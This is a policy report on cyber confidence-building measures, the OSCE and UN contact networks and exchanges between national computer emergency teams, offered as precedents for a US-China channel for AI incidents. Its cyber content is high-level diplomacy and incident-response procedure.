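# Cyber confidence-building measures and emergency-team channels as precedents for sharing AI incidents

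## Why states set up channels for cyber incidents

Governments use several kinds of channel to tell each other about cyber incidents, meaning break-ins, outages and other harmful events in computer networks. Foreign ministries keep lists of officials to call, national technical teams share data about intrusions, and some rival powers keep crisis lines open between their leaders. Most of the formal agreements date from 2012 or later. Governments set up these channels because, when they find an intruder in an important network, they often cannot tell who it is or what it wants, and may have to act before they find out. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence. The cyber channels are among its closest precedents.

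### The first hours of an incident

Suppose that engineers at a national electricity company find an unknown program on the machines that control its substations. Criminals may have put it there to lock the company's files and demand a ransom. A foreign intelligence service may be using it to copy documents, or a military unit may want to be able to cut the power in a future war. The program may also be a worm, which copies itself from machine to machine and has arrived by accident. At first the evidence can look much the same in each case, because thieves, spies and saboteurs all start by getting in, staying in and looking around. States sometimes place offensive tools in an adversary's systems well before a conflict, and Pleil (2025), in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, notes that such "prepositioning" is hard to tell from espionage.

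Real incidents mix these categories. The WannaCry program of 2017 locked computers in thousands of organisations, including hospitals, and demanded payment, as an ordinary criminal attack would. It also drew on tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, as Hitchens and Gallagher (2018) recount in *Building Confidence in the Cybersphere*. Radicevic (2018), in *Promoting Cyber Stability between States*, lists it among attacks so broad and sophisticated that many experts suspected a state was behind them.

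Attribution is the judgment about who carried out an incident or bears responsibility for it. An investigator has to trace the incident from a machine to the people who controlled it, and then to any government that sent them. Either step can fail. Criminals rent servers all over the world, so a machine's location proves little about who used it. States hire outside groups, which lets them deny involvement. Some intruders plant false traces, such as words in another language or code from another group's tools, and some work from equipment they have taken over from another intruder. Radicevic adds that even an accurate and timely attribution can leave the link between the perpetrator and a suspected state unproven.

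The rules for responding are also unclear. Hitchens and Gallagher describe a loose understanding that a cyber operation counts as an armed attack only if its scale and effects match those of a conventional one, but no agreement on how severe that is. By 2013, a United Nations research institute had counted more than 47 states whose cyber programmes gave the armed forces some role. A wrong guess about the substations could therefore, in principle, set off a military response.

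The government can ask the state it suspects. Radicevic argues for this because the first few hours matter most and are also when confusion and misattribution are most likely. A secure line to the suspected state could bring facts about the attack, help limit the damage and let the two governments manage the public reaction together. But if the suspected state is responsible, its operators can learn from the question that the victim has found them, and they can erase their traces or move elsewhere in the network. Asking an innocent state is much less risky and may bring help. The government has to choose without knowing which case it is in, and if it doesn't ask, it may act on a mistaken belief that a phone call would have corrected.

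These channels are meant to prevent unintended escalation, a risk Pleil considers high. She also reports, however, that none of the false-flag operations she discusses has led to an escalation of conflict. Governments may be more careful than feared, or they may have been lucky. The absence of an accidental cyber war is only weak evidence that the channels work, because we would also expect it if the danger had been overstated.

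### Confidence-building measures

Most formal cyber channels are confidence-building measures (CBMs), a type of diplomatic tool that Europe developed during the Cold War. CBMs are steps, usually voluntary, that states take to exchange information or keep in contact so that they do not misread each other's actions. The best-known early example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed in 1963 to reduce the risk that an accident, a miscalculation or a surprise attack would start a nuclear war. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, states from both blocs explained that they wanted such measures because military activities could alarm other states that "lack clear and timely information about the nature of such activities". An army moving towards a border for an exercise can look much like an invasion force, and advance notice helps other states tell the difference.

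Hitchens and Gallagher distinguish CBMs from arms control agreements and norms. Arms control agreements are legally binding and limit what states may own or do. Norms are standards of behaviour, for instance that a state should not knowingly let others launch attacks from its territory. CBMs are voluntary and mainly make states more visible to one another, although some military ones also restrict what armed forces do. They usually come without agreed ways to check compliance or settle disputes. Pleil still calls them politically binding, because a state that breaks a public promise loses reputation and trust. She adds that they can help to prevent a war that nobody wants, but not one that somebody has decided to start.

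Under Cold War confidence-building measures, states exchanged data on forces and budgets, announced large troop movements, sent observers to each other's exercises, inspected and flew over each other's territory, and in some cases accepted limits on military activity. Radicevic traces the cyber measures to the Vienna Document of 1990, a package of military transparency measures from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body of 57 states that includes the United States and Russia. Diplomats who adapted the model for cyber incidents kept the exchange of information and the lines of contact but dropped the military parts. Pleil reports that, as of late 2025, states had adopted no cyber confidence-building measure with a dedicated verification mechanism.

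### Why nobody can count cyber weapons

Malicious software is harder to count and inspect than tanks, which are large, expensive and visible from the air. An inspector's count of the tanks in a depot will still be accurate a week later, but the owner of malicious software can copy it without limit, keep it on any storage device and send it around the world in seconds. States have not agreed on what a cyber weapon is, and inspectors cannot always tell from a tool what it is for. A program that scans a network for weak points can help an attacker find a way in, a defender find what to repair and an intelligence service find trends. Radicevic doubts that there will ever be a cyber equivalent of the Treaty on Open Skies, under which states fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory.

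Inspection would also destroy the value of some of what it examined. Intelligence services collect zero-days for later use. A zero-day is a vulnerability (a flaw in a system that an intruder can exploit) that the product's maker does not yet know of or has not fixed. Zero-days are valuable only while few people know of them, so a state that revealed its collection to foreign inspectors would lose that value. The inspectors would also need technical access to national systems, and might learn where those systems are weak.

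Secrecy alone does not rule out inspection. Pleil points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors enter highly sensitive nuclear sites with the consent of the states that own them. As I read her argument, methods that leave little to inspect are the harder obstacle.

In a technique called living off the land, an intruder enters through a legitimate remote-access service and then uses the administrative tools already on the machine. There is no special program to find, and the capability is largely the operators' skill.

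Budgets are a poor substitute for inspection because the same software and skills are used on civilian and military networks, for both defence and attack. Pleil sees some value in tracking whom a state recruits and what it pays companies that sell offensive tools, at least alongside other evidence, but this shows a trend at best.

So a state cannot verify in peacetime what cyber capabilities a rival has, and after an incident it cannot easily check what the rival tells it. A suspected government can use a channel to quickly deny any involvement with the program in the substations. But the channel does not make the denial credible, because the victim often has little to compare it with beyond its own evidence and that government's past conduct.

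### Diplomats, technicians and leaders

What a channel can be used for depends on who answers it. Diplomatic channels usually run through a point of contact, an office or official that each state names to receive and answer messages about incidents. The OSCE's members agreed in 2013 to nominate such contacts. A government can use them to ask whether another government knows of hostile traffic coming from its territory, and to seek assurances that it will investigate and that it did not order the operation. A foreign ministry official can commit a government in a way that an engineer cannot, but probably cannot read a server log and may need hours or days to get an answer cleared.

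Technical channels connect computer emergency response teams (CERTs, sometimes called CSIRTs), which receive reports of computer security incidents and help contain them. A national CERT does this for a country. The teams exchange indicators of compromise, which are traces of an intrusion that others can search for, such as an internet address or a file fingerprint. They also ask each other for help, for example to disconnect a server that is sending malicious traffic. One team can tell another that a machine in the other team's country is attacking a power company. This accuses nobody, because the machine's owner may be a victim too. That keeps the political risk low, but it also means that even a useful reply gives no assurance about what the government intends.

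Hotlines between leaders and other crisis lines carry warnings. A president's office might use one to report that an incident is under way, that the government considers it serious, or that an operation has gone out of control. Such a line reaches people who can halt a military response. But using it signals alarm, so it is poorly suited to the intrusions that governments deal with every week.

In the case of the electricity company, the national CERT would ask its foreign counterpart about the suspicious addresses, and the foreign ministry might put a more pointed question to its own contact. The countries' leaders would probably contact each other only if the power went out. These channels work well only if the offices inside each country also talk to one another, and Radicevic describes the OSCE's network of contacts partly as a way to coordinate the response across a whole government.

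### Sharing, notice and response

The phrase "information sharing" covers activities that make very different demands on a government:

| Function | What states exchange | When | What the sender gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine information sharing | National strategies, views on threats, lists of terms | On a schedule, or when convenient | Little |
| Notice of a particular incident | A message that an event has happened, with some technical facts | Within hours or days | Knowledge of what it has detected and, often, of where it was weak |
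| Joint response | Logs, help with an investigation, disconnection of servers, coordinated public statements | During and after the incident | Some control over the investigation and its timing |

A state can publish its cyber strategy every year without telling a rival about an intrusion. Hitchens and Gallagher found in 2018 that vague wording, national security concerns, privacy worries and complicated relations between governments and private companies had severely hindered states from implementing cyber agreements. The problems were worst in sharing threat information early and cooperating on investigations, including identifying perpetrators. By comparison, a state could name a contact by itself or with its neighbours.

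Pleil observes that measures with a concrete product, such as naming a contact, are the easiest to monitor, and that regional secretariats often publish progress on them. Much of the rest is hard to identify or not public. A full directory of contacts therefore does not show how many incident notices states exchange, if any.

Hitchens and Gallagher proposed a shared scheme for classifying cyber activity by its effects, to make notices easier. A government could then report that an intrusion had cut power to a region without saying who did it or why, so the warning would not have to wait for attribution.

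### Who sends the notice

A victim's notice comes from the state that suffered the incident. It may go to the suspected state, as a question or a complaint, or to third states that could be hit next. The sender knows the damage but not necessarily the cause, and the notice reveals something about the sender's defences and its ability to detect incidents. The conversation Radicevic describes, in which an affected state contacts the suspected state, begins with such a notice.

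A source's notice comes from the state where the incident began, whether in a government agency, in a company or on servers that a criminal had rented. The sender may know the cause before anyone else has felt the effects. If a worm escapes from the network it was built for, for example, its makers could tell other states which systems it attacks and how to stop it. An early warning might spare thousands of machines, but the makers would be admitting that they had built the worm. A state that is attacking on purpose has no reason to send such a notice, so these notices will probably come mainly after accidents, thefts and losses of control, and only from a government that fears the spread of the harm more than the embarrassment.

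The distinction matters for the new channel between Washington and Beijing. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. Such a warning would be a notice from the source of the incident.

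## The OSCE measures and the network of national contact points

The OSCE was the first multilateral organisation to adopt confidence-building measures for cyber incidents. Its participating states, which include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. The OSCE is a harder test of such measures than an alliance would be, because some governments on its contact list suspect others of attacking them.

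In April 2012 the states set up an informal working group to draft the measures. They adopted the first eleven as Decision 1106 on 3 December 2013, at a session in Kyiv. The session lasted ten minutes, according to its official record, the OSCE's *Special Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2013). Within three months Russian forces had entered Crimea. The working group, chaired by the United States, kept negotiating, and on 10 March 2016 the same 57 states adopted five more measures as Decision 1202. The OSCE's *1092nd Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2016) also lists a Ukrainian statement on Russia's "ongoing aggression" under a later agenda item that day. Russia's delegation said the agreement showed that states could reach consensus on information security "regardless of the political situation".

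They did so with different views of what they had signed. In 2013 Russia attached a statement that it would apply the measures while firmly committed to non-interference and to each state's right to govern the internet in its "national information space". In 2016 the United States attached a statement about free expression and the role of companies and civil society in running the internet. The Russian Foreign Ministry said that the 2016 text reflected the main elements of its approach, notably that the measures are voluntary and that states have the key role in protecting critical infrastructure.

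The OSCE describes the 2013 measures as transparency measures and the 2016 ones as cooperative. All are non-binding, although according to the OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security*, all 57 states made a political commitment to follow them. Most begin with some version of "participating States will voluntarily". A state that reports its views on threats, or its national strategy, decides how much to include. A few measures are worded more firmly. Under CBM 8, for example, states "will nominate" a point of contact, and under CBM 11 their experts will meet at least three times a year, but a general clause in the decision keeps even these activities voluntary.

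When OSCE states adopted the second set of measures, Secretary General Lamberto Zannier said in a press release (OSCE, 2016) that the states would go on to develop more. They have not adopted any since. In 2017 they decided to stop adding measures for the time being and work on the sixteen they had.

### Asking a suspected state

In the earlier example, the government whose electricity company found an unknown program in its substations might suspect another OSCE state. Pleil treats four of the measures as a single crisis mechanism: the contact network (CBM 8), consultations (CBM 3), the OSCE's communications platforms (CBM 10) and protected channels (CBM 13).

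The government would start with the contact network. Under CBM 8, each state names at least one point of contact and can add the details of the national bodies that handle incidents. The contacts are typically technical staff from a national CERT and foreign ministry officials. States update the details every year and report any change within 30 days. Decision 1106 sets no threshold for using the list, so any state may write to any other without proof or permission. It doesn't prescribe the content of the message or set a deadline for replying. A further clause encourages states to arrange rapid communication at policy level, so that a government can raise an incident as a national security matter.

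If an exchange between contacts does not settle the matter, the government can propose consultations. Under CBM 3, states will "on a voluntary basis and at the appropriate level" consult to reduce the risk of misperception and of political or military tension. According to Pleil, the measure is intended for a state that has detected a serious incident and suspects another participant on limited information. The state can ask for an explanation, an end to the activity, or help. The talks are bilateral and discreet, which suits a government that doesn't want to accuse another publicly, perhaps because it would have to reveal how it knows. The suspected state may agree to talk, refuse, or not reply. The decision does not provide for a mediator or a finding of fact.

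For some years CBM 3 was little more than that one sentence. The OSCE's existing crisis procedures were for conventional military activities, and Pleil finds that they do not carry over easily to cyber incidents. Germany and Switzerland took on the measure under Adopt-a-CBM, a scheme in which volunteers have worked since 2018 on how to put particular measures into practice. The two countries developed procedures for requesting information and consultations after an incident. States rehearsed these procedures in a 2024 tabletop exercise, in which officials talked through a fictional incident. A follow-up exercise in 2025 also used the real contacts and message forms.

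Under CBM 13, states will "conduct activities for officials and experts" in support of protected communication, and will clarify how to handle requests. The measure does not itself create a protected channel. For that, states use the OSCE Communications Network, an existing computer system that links their capitals and that the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre runs. They agreed in 2013 to explore using it for cyber matters but did not approve this until 2017. With the United States as the adopter of CBM 13, states also drew up nine standard templates for reporting an incident, requesting information, expressing concern or seeking consultations.

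In the substation case, an official would look up the contact, fill in a template and send it over the network, and might later propose a meeting. The other state is free to do nothing at each step. The victim could infer a little from its silence, since an innocent government often has reasons to help, but not much, because a ministry may also be slow or may not know what its own intelligence services are doing.

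### Checking that somebody answers

The figure that the OSCE cites most often is the share of states that have named a contact. In a June 2024 OSCE news item, its cyber security officer, Szilvia Tóth, put this at 98%, or 56 of the 57 states, up from about 60% in 2015. A state is included once it has named one contact, technical or political. The figure is easy to confuse with the 98% in the OSCE's 2023 tenth-anniversary booklet, which is the share of states that carry out at least one of the sixteen measures. Pleil suspects that this one measure is in most cases CBM 8, so the two figures probably reflect much the same thing.

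A list like this goes out of date as officials change jobs, so since 2016 the OSCE Secretariat has run communications checks, which are test messages to the points of contact. It now runs them twice a year. In the simplest check, contacts have 24 hours to confirm that their details are correct. In a harder one, they have 48 hours to deal with a fictional cross-border incident, which can mean consulting other agencies at home and contacts in other states. They use the same templates as they would in a real incident.

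The Secretariat reports participation and response times to the states in anonymised form. Pleil says the response rate is good overall but gives no figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether "good" means 70% or 95%, whether the rate fell after 2022, or whether a particular government has stopped replying. A check is also an easy test in that everyone knows it is an exercise and nobody has to admit anything. A high response rate would show that messages arrive and people read them, but it would be weaker evidence of how a contact would respond to a question that implied an accusation.

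### The sixteen measures in practice

Pleil's study for interface, a European think tank, tries to find out in detail what states have done with the measures. It was funded by the German Foundation for Peace Research. Using documents and expert interviews, she gave each measure one of four ratings: not implemented, implemented but not widely, widely implemented, or too little data to say. "Widely" means that a large majority of states carry out the measure or take part in activities meant to implement it.

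| Measure | What states agreed to do | Pleil's rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM 1 | Share views on cyber threats | Not widely | Advisories on an internal platform; some states regularly send threat reports |
| CBM 2 | Help national agencies cooperate across borders | Too little data | Regional exercises |
| CBM 3 | Consult to reduce misperception | Widely | Exercises in 2024 and 2025 |
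| CBM 4 | Share steps taken for an open and secure internet | Not widely | Updates at meetings; a questionnaire in 2024 |
| CBM 5 | Use the OSCE as a forum for good practice and training | Widely | Workshops and exercises |
| CBM 6 | Have laws that allow quick cooperation against cybercrime | Widely | 85% of states have signed or ratified the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime |
| CBM 7 | Share national strategies and structures | Widely | More than 200 documents online by 2019 |
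| CBM 8 | Name a point of contact | Widely | All states but one |
| CBM 9 | Share national terminology | Widely, for the glossary | More than 2,000 terms |
| CBM 10 | Exchange views over OSCE platforms | Widely | Mostly threat reports on the Communications Network |
| CBM 11 | Meet at least three times a year | Widely | Usually four meetings a year |
| CBM 12 | Hold workshops and regional exchanges | Not widely | Training for small groups of states since 2017 |
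| CBM 13 | Support protected channels | Widely | Nine templates; most states connected to the network |
| CBM 14 | Promote partnerships with companies | Widely, much of it implicit | National policies and a 2023 report |
| CBM 15 | Work together to protect critical infrastructure | Widely, much of it implicit | 35 of 57 states have or are developing scales of incident severity |
| CBM 16 | Encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities | Not widely | Few national policies |

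Eleven of the sixteen measures are rated "widely implemented", but the rating covers very different kinds of implementation. Pleil separates explicit implementation, where a state acts because of a measure, from implicit implementation, where a state acts for its own reasons but still serves the measure's purpose. CBM 6 is the clearest implicit case. The Budapest Convention came into force in 2004, nine years before the OSCE adopted the measure, and Pleil stresses that states did not pass their cybercrime laws because of the OSCE. Much of the progress on severity scales likewise comes from European Union law.

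Cooperation on the glossary under CBM 9 stopped short of shared definitions. In a project led by Serbia, students extracted more than 1,800 terms from 225 official documents. The 2013 text also set a longer-term aim of a glossary that all states would agree on, but states have dropped that aim because the terms often reflect their political differences. A contact who receives an incident notice can look up how the sender's country defines "critical infrastructure", but may find that the term means something different at home.

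The rating for CBM 3 is the most important one for incidents and the easiest to misread. Pleil rates the measure as widely implemented because the procedures exist and states have practised them, but she also writes that it has "not yet been applied in a real case". A reader who saw only the rating might conclude that OSCE states regularly consult each other about cyber incidents.

The study has other limits. Its four levels have no numerical thresholds, and many of its sources on the OSCE are the organisation's own booklet, online course and statements to the United Nations. Nobody has systematically verified what states do under the measures. The ratings are best read as a summary of activity, since they don't measure whether that activity made any government less likely to misjudge another.

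### Uses on record

The Secretariat does not track how often states use the contact list. The public evidence consists of a few accounts that governments have given, mainly at the UN, where some were arguing for a similar directory. Pleil reports three:

- Kazakhstan asked another state for information through the network during a cyber incident.
- The Czech Republic used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to warn other states about malicious activity against hospitals.
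- Germany has since May 2022 used it to share information on major incidents, among them the 2023 operation against Südwestfalen-IT, a company that runs computer services for local authorities in North Rhine-Westphalia.

The Czech and German uses of the network are notices from a victim or warnings to third states that might be affected next. The Kazakh one is a request for information, possibly to the state from whose territory the traffic came, though Pleil doesn't name the other country or say what it answered. None of the three examples shows a government warning others about an incident that began with its own agencies or companies, or raising a suspicion with the state it suspects.

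The statement that no state has used CBM 3 in a real case rests on Pleil's interviews with experts. Officials in a small professional community would probably know if a state had formally invoked the procedure, so it is reasonable to accept that the experts knew of no formal use by December 2025. It does not follow that OSCE states have never consulted over a suspected cyber operation. The measure exists partly so that governments can talk without publicity, and two governments that did so successfully would have little reason to announce it. They could also talk through an embassy, or over a bilateral line like the one Washington and Moscow set up in 2013, without calling it CBM 3.

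The small number of public examples is still some evidence that incident notices are not routine, at least among friendly states with little to hide. Governments that wanted to promote contact networks at the UN had a motive to advertise their best examples, yet only a handful are public after roughly a decade of the OSCE network. Between rivals, we would expect few public examples whether or not notices were routine.

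### After February 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine broke much of the trust the measures were meant to build. At the UN, Denmark's representative said that the attack, including Russia's malicious cyber operations, went directly against confidence-building. Other areas of OSCE cooperation became blocked. Europol, the European Union's police agency, has suspended its cooperation agreement with Russia. That agreement had been another route for exchanging information about cybercrime.

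Activity under the cyber measures, at least, continued after the invasion. The states kept the working group and the directory. The exercises on consultations took place after the invasion, and Pleil writes that all participating states engaged constructively in the 2024 exercise. The working group met on 2 June 2026, and Virtual Routes (2026), a cybersecurity organisation, reports that one of its directors briefed the group on artificial intelligence on 23 November.

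Germany even began to send more information about major incidents through the network in May 2022, citing heightened tensions in the region. Pleil takes this as a sign that the crisis has brought some states closer together. That seems right, but the OSCE intended the measures to help governments that might otherwise fight. Governments that share an adversary have good reasons to warn each other and would probably do so through the European Union or NATO anyway.

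Attendance at the annual meeting of the points of contact gives a rough idea of how engaged the states are:

| Meeting | People | States represented |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 86 | 51 |
| June 2025 | 69 | 41 |
| June 2026 | 63 | 41 |

The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from the OSCE's notices for those years. Ten states fewer than in 2024 is a noticeable drop, but three meetings are too few to establish a trend, and the invasion was already more than two years old at the first of them. Funding may be part of the explanation. The Netherlands and the United States paid for the 2024 meeting, Germany and the Netherlands for the 2025 one, and all three for the 2026 one. The notices do not list the states that attended, so it is unclear from them whether Russian and Ukrainian contacts still attend the same meetings.

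As far as the public record shows, the contact list, communication checks, meetings and exercises have survived. Maintaining them takes few resources, and neither side gives up anything by doing so. The public record does not show whether Russia and the states that support Ukraine have exchanged any incident notices through the network since 2022.

### The United Nations directory

Many states belong to no regional network, and in 2013 and 2015 groups of government experts at the UN recommended that states name contacts worldwide. All member states agreed on a global directory only in 2022 and settled how it would work in 2023. It opened in May 2024 with contacts from 92 states. By mid-2025 about 120 of the UN's 193 members had joined and named around 300 contacts. As in the OSCE, most states named both a diplomat and a technician, and many chose the people who already served in a regional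 network.

The UN's disarmament office keeps the directory on a password-protected website. Unlike the OSCE, it offers no channel for the messages themselves. States use the directory to find each other and then agree on a channel of their own. On the other hand, the UN text is more explicit about the steps. The official who makes an inquiry:

1. calls or emails the contact and gives a name and affiliation;
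2. describes the incident in as much detail as possible;
3. asks for further information and indicates how urgent the matter is;
4. proposes a channel and names the agency that will lead on the incident.

The contact who receives a message should answer at once if possible. Otherwise, the contact should confirm that the government will look into the matter, estimate when it will reply as appropriate, and agree on a channel and a lead agency. Both sides should keep the exchange confidential and share it with third parties only if both consent. These steps are voluntary, and a contact who replies that the government is looking into the matter has followed the procedure even if no further answer comes.

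The disarmament office tests the directory twice a year with a message that asks contacts only to confirm receipt within 48 hours. In the two tests of 2024, the response rate was 60–70%, even though replying required no judgment or clearance. The directory was new, and some of the failures were presumably due to wrong addresses and full inboxes, which the tests are meant to find. But a government with intruders in its power grid could not count on an answer. In March 2025 the UN also held its first online exercise, which simulated using the directory across time zones.

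States have not settled what an incident notice should contain. In March 2024, Russia's representative, Irina Tyazhlova, called for standard templates that would specify the nature of a request and the information sought, particularly technical data (*Statement by Representative of the Russian Federation Ms.Irina Tyazhlova*). Russia had by then named its foreign ministry and its national computer incident centre as contacts. She wanted the directory to become the basis for consultations about worrying activity and for "depoliticized" cooperation. Her condition was that no state should use a confidence-building measure to make biased political assessments of another's conduct and then follow them with sanctions.

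Western governments see the purpose of sharing differently. Pleil's discussion of CBM 2 lists confident attribution and collective action such as sanctions among the reasons states need timely information about threats. She cites the intrusion into the German parliament, where attribution relied heavily on information from partners. Russia's condition would rule out that use. A European government could hardly accept it, since it would have to disregard what it had learned from an exchange when deciding how to respond. Russia has little reason to supply technical data that might be used to justify sanctions. According to Digital Watch, a service that reports on digital policy, some delegates went further and called for the removal of unilateral coercive measures so that all states could take part fully.

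The wording of a template matters for the same reason. A template that requires technical data makes a victim show what it has detected before it can ask a question, and the recipient can set aside an inquiry without the data as incomplete. Without that requirement, a state can use the form to send a bare accusation. This is an inference from how such forms work, and neither side has stated it as a position. Pleil does report that delegates have already discussed misuse of the directory, and cites interventions by France in December 2024 and Germany in February 2025. The UN Secretariat has proposed a template, but states have not agreed on it. The OSCE has nine templates, and its members include both Russia and the United States, which suggests that agreement is possible, at least where nobody has to reply.

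The UN working group that created the directory began in 2021 and ended with a consensus report in July 2025. The report provided the basis for a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which has taken over the discussion of templates. In the same report, states reaffirmed eight UN measures and proposed a study of how to use them in severe incidents that affect critical infrastructure. Pleil concludes that states have not fully defined the directory's purpose, and some also see it as a platform for training. The OSCE's points of contact spent the first day of their 2026 meeting on the new mechanism and its possible links with regional networks.

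### A phone book or a community

Tóth said in 2024 that the OSCE network is "not simply a virtual phonebook but a living community of cyber practitioners". She was answering a common suspicion that governments can report near-perfect compliance because they have exchanged names and telephone numbers, even though they do not call each other.

Sceptics can draw much of their case from the OSCE itself. The 2023 booklet describes the transformation of "a list of names into a community" as having already happened. Yet the OSCE's *Strengthening the Work of the Confidence-Building Measure 8 Point of Contact*, which describes a project for the same network that runs to the end of 2026, still presents this as an aim and says the network has "significant untapped potential". Sceptics can also point to the few public uses, the falling attendance and the lack of a known consultation under CBM 3. Only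 some of the states regularly use the Communications Network, and they mostly send threat reports over it, which are less like a notice about a particular incident than the name of the crisis mechanism suggests.

The OSCE's reply still has substance, because the network is more than a phone book. It holds annual meetings, study visits and exercises in which strangers solve a problem together within 48 hours. The visits have included governments that are not political allies. Contacts who have met are more likely to recognise a name, and perhaps to answer the telephone at night or to say informally that an answer will take a day. Pleil also argues that one shouldn't judge such measures only by countable outputs, because they also build a habit of talking. That is plausible but would be hard to disprove, because on this argument a quiet network and a thriving one can look the same from outside.

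Judging by the public evidence, the network is a well-maintained contact directory with a professional community around it, probably strongest among states that already trust one another. The directory has some value because it costs little and a government that needs to reach a rival's technical team in the first hours of an incident will not have time to find out who they are. There is much less support for the claim that the network provides a working crisis channel between adversaries, since the published cases do not show adversaries using it to contact each other.

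The OSCE could settle part of this argument without exposing any individual state. It could publish the overall response rate of its communications checks, as UN officials have done for theirs. States could also agree to let the OSCE count the incident notices they exchange, without recording who sent them or what they contained.

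## How national computer emergency teams exchange incident data

Most incident data that crosses borders probably goes directly from one national CERT to another rather than through the OSCE or UN directories. Response teams had been cooperating in this way for more than twenty years before OSCE states adopted their first confidence-building measures. The data usually concerns infected computers, fraudulent websites and servers that control malicious programs. The sending team wants somebody abroad to clean or disconnect a machine, and it can request this without asking what the other government knew.

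### From a suspicious address to a reply

Suppose the unknown program in the electricity company example contacts the same foreign internet address every hour. The company gives its logs to the national CERT. An analyst there confirms that the traffic is malicious and looks up the address in a public registry to find the network it belongs to. Teams often write directly to the company that runs such a network, but a foreign hosting company may ignore a stranger, and the CERT in its own country is more likely to know whom to call.

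The machine at that address may belong to another victim. In October 2026 a working group of FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, drew attention to residential proxies, which are programs that make home devices relay other people's traffic, almost always without the owner's knowledge.

The analyst can find the right colleague in a directory of teams, such as the one run by TF-CSIRT, a European association of response teams. The directory's entry for RU-CERT, a Russian non-profit team, gives a postal address, the internet domains the team covers and its working hours, 10:00 to 19:00 Moscow time. Some entries also include an encryption key, which the analyst can use to send messages that only that team can read and to check that signed replies are genuine.

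The message can be short, with just the address, the exact times of the connections, perhaps a fingerprint of the program, and what the sender would like the other team to do. Network operators move addresses from one customer to another, so without the times the operator may identify the wrong customer. The analyst would normally leave out the electricity company's name and anything that reveals how its engineers found the program.

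The analyst puts a sharing label before the technical details. The labels come from FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a set of rules on who else may see a piece of information. A British government centre for infrastructure security created the protocol in 1999, and FIRST took over its standardisation in 2015, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. The protocol is useful because organisations around the world classify information under schemes that do not always match, as Kopriva (2022) explains in *TLP 2.0 is here*.

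| Label | Who may see the information | What the foreign CERT could do in the substation case |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only | Read the message, but not pass the address to the hosting company |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Search its own records |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know | Contact the hosting company and warn its own power companies |
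| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not over public channels | Ask other response teams to search for the same traces |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Publish the traces, which the intruders could then read too |

TLP:AMBER suits this case best because the organisations a national team serves count as its clients under the protocol, so the team can involve the people who have to act. The sender may add restrictions, and a recipient who wants to share more widely must get explicit permission. But FIRST says the protocol is not a formal classification scheme, and the text contains no penalties. A team that ignores a label may lose other teams' trust if they find out.

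The foreign CERT checks that the address is in its country and that the logs make sense, then asks the network operator to look at the machine. Disconnecting it stops the traffic at once, but also alerts the intruders and may destroy evidence. Watching it for a few days might reveal other victims, so the two teams should agree on a plan before the operator acts. The most useful reply would include the machine's own logs, since these can show which other companies the intruders have reached. The operator may refuse to hand them over without a court order, in which case the foreign CERT may report only that the machine is now offline.

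Sometimes a team that is emailed about a server never replies. The team may be very small, or the email address may be out of date. Pleil writes that capacity is a prerequisite for carrying out confidence-building measures, and teams also need it to answer such emails. The analyst who reads the message may not know who can approve an answer. A blog post that FIRST published in July 2026 lists unclear decision authority among the common problems in hundreds of operations and exercises. Another agency may also have told the team to leave the machine alone. The sender usually can't tell which of these is the reason.

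The sender can at least see whether the traffic stops, a check that a diplomat who receives a denial lacks. This is a large part of why technical exchanges can work with little trust. But the check is narrow, because the intruders may have moved to another server.

### FIRST, APCERT and bilateral memoranda

Teams abroad are more likely to answer if they already know the sender, and several organisations exist largely to build these relationships. The global one, FIRST, was founded in 1990 after a worm called WANK spread through computer networks and exposed poor coordination among response teams. It had 492 member teams in 92 countries in 2019, according to FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*. By January 2026 it had more than 820 in over 110 countries, according to SecurityBrief's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). Members include national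 CERTs, US government cyber defenders, and teams at companies such as Google, Airbus and Samsung.

A team that wants to join FIRST tells it which members the team already works with. Members can join groups on particular topics and share technical data and tools. They also meet in person, and about 700 people attended the annual conference in Denver in June 2026. That autumn, FIRST's chair explained why people should still travel to such events when they could hold a video call. FIRST cannot order a member to answer another member's request, so whether a request gets an answer depends a good deal on whether the two analysts have met.

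FIRST has also begun to support diplomatic work. In July 2026 it announced a project with the German Foreign Office and the Economic Community of West African States to support regional cyber confidence-building measures.

National and other teams in Asia and the Pacific founded a regional group, APCERT, in 2003. Its members include teams from China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The group refers to member "economies", which avoids the question of whether Taiwan is a state. Every year APCERT runs a drill in which the teams work through the same invented incident, analyse sample files and contact each other as they would in a real case. The drill tests more technical skill than an OSCE communications check does, but it is also only an exercise, so it is similarly weak evidence of how teams act in real incidents. APCERT and FIRST scheduled a joint meeting in Busan for November 2026, with the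 South Korean national team, KrCERT/CC, as host.

Two teams that exchange a lot of data may also sign a memorandum of understanding. The memorandum typically specifies the contacts, the kinds of information the teams will share and how they will protect it. It is usually not legally binding, but it can help the arrangement survive when the people who set it up change jobs, and a junior analyst can point to it when a superior asks why data is going to a foreign government.

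### Contacts between rivals

China's national team, CNCERT, joined FIRST in 2002 and had working contacts with American teams while the two governments were accusing each other of hacking. In June 2013 its director, Huang Chengqing, told the newspaper *China Daily* that CNCERT had received 32 cases from the United States in the first four months of that year. He said the team had handled most of them promptly, except for a few that lacked sufficient proof. He also complained that Americans were publicising cases they had never reported to his team.

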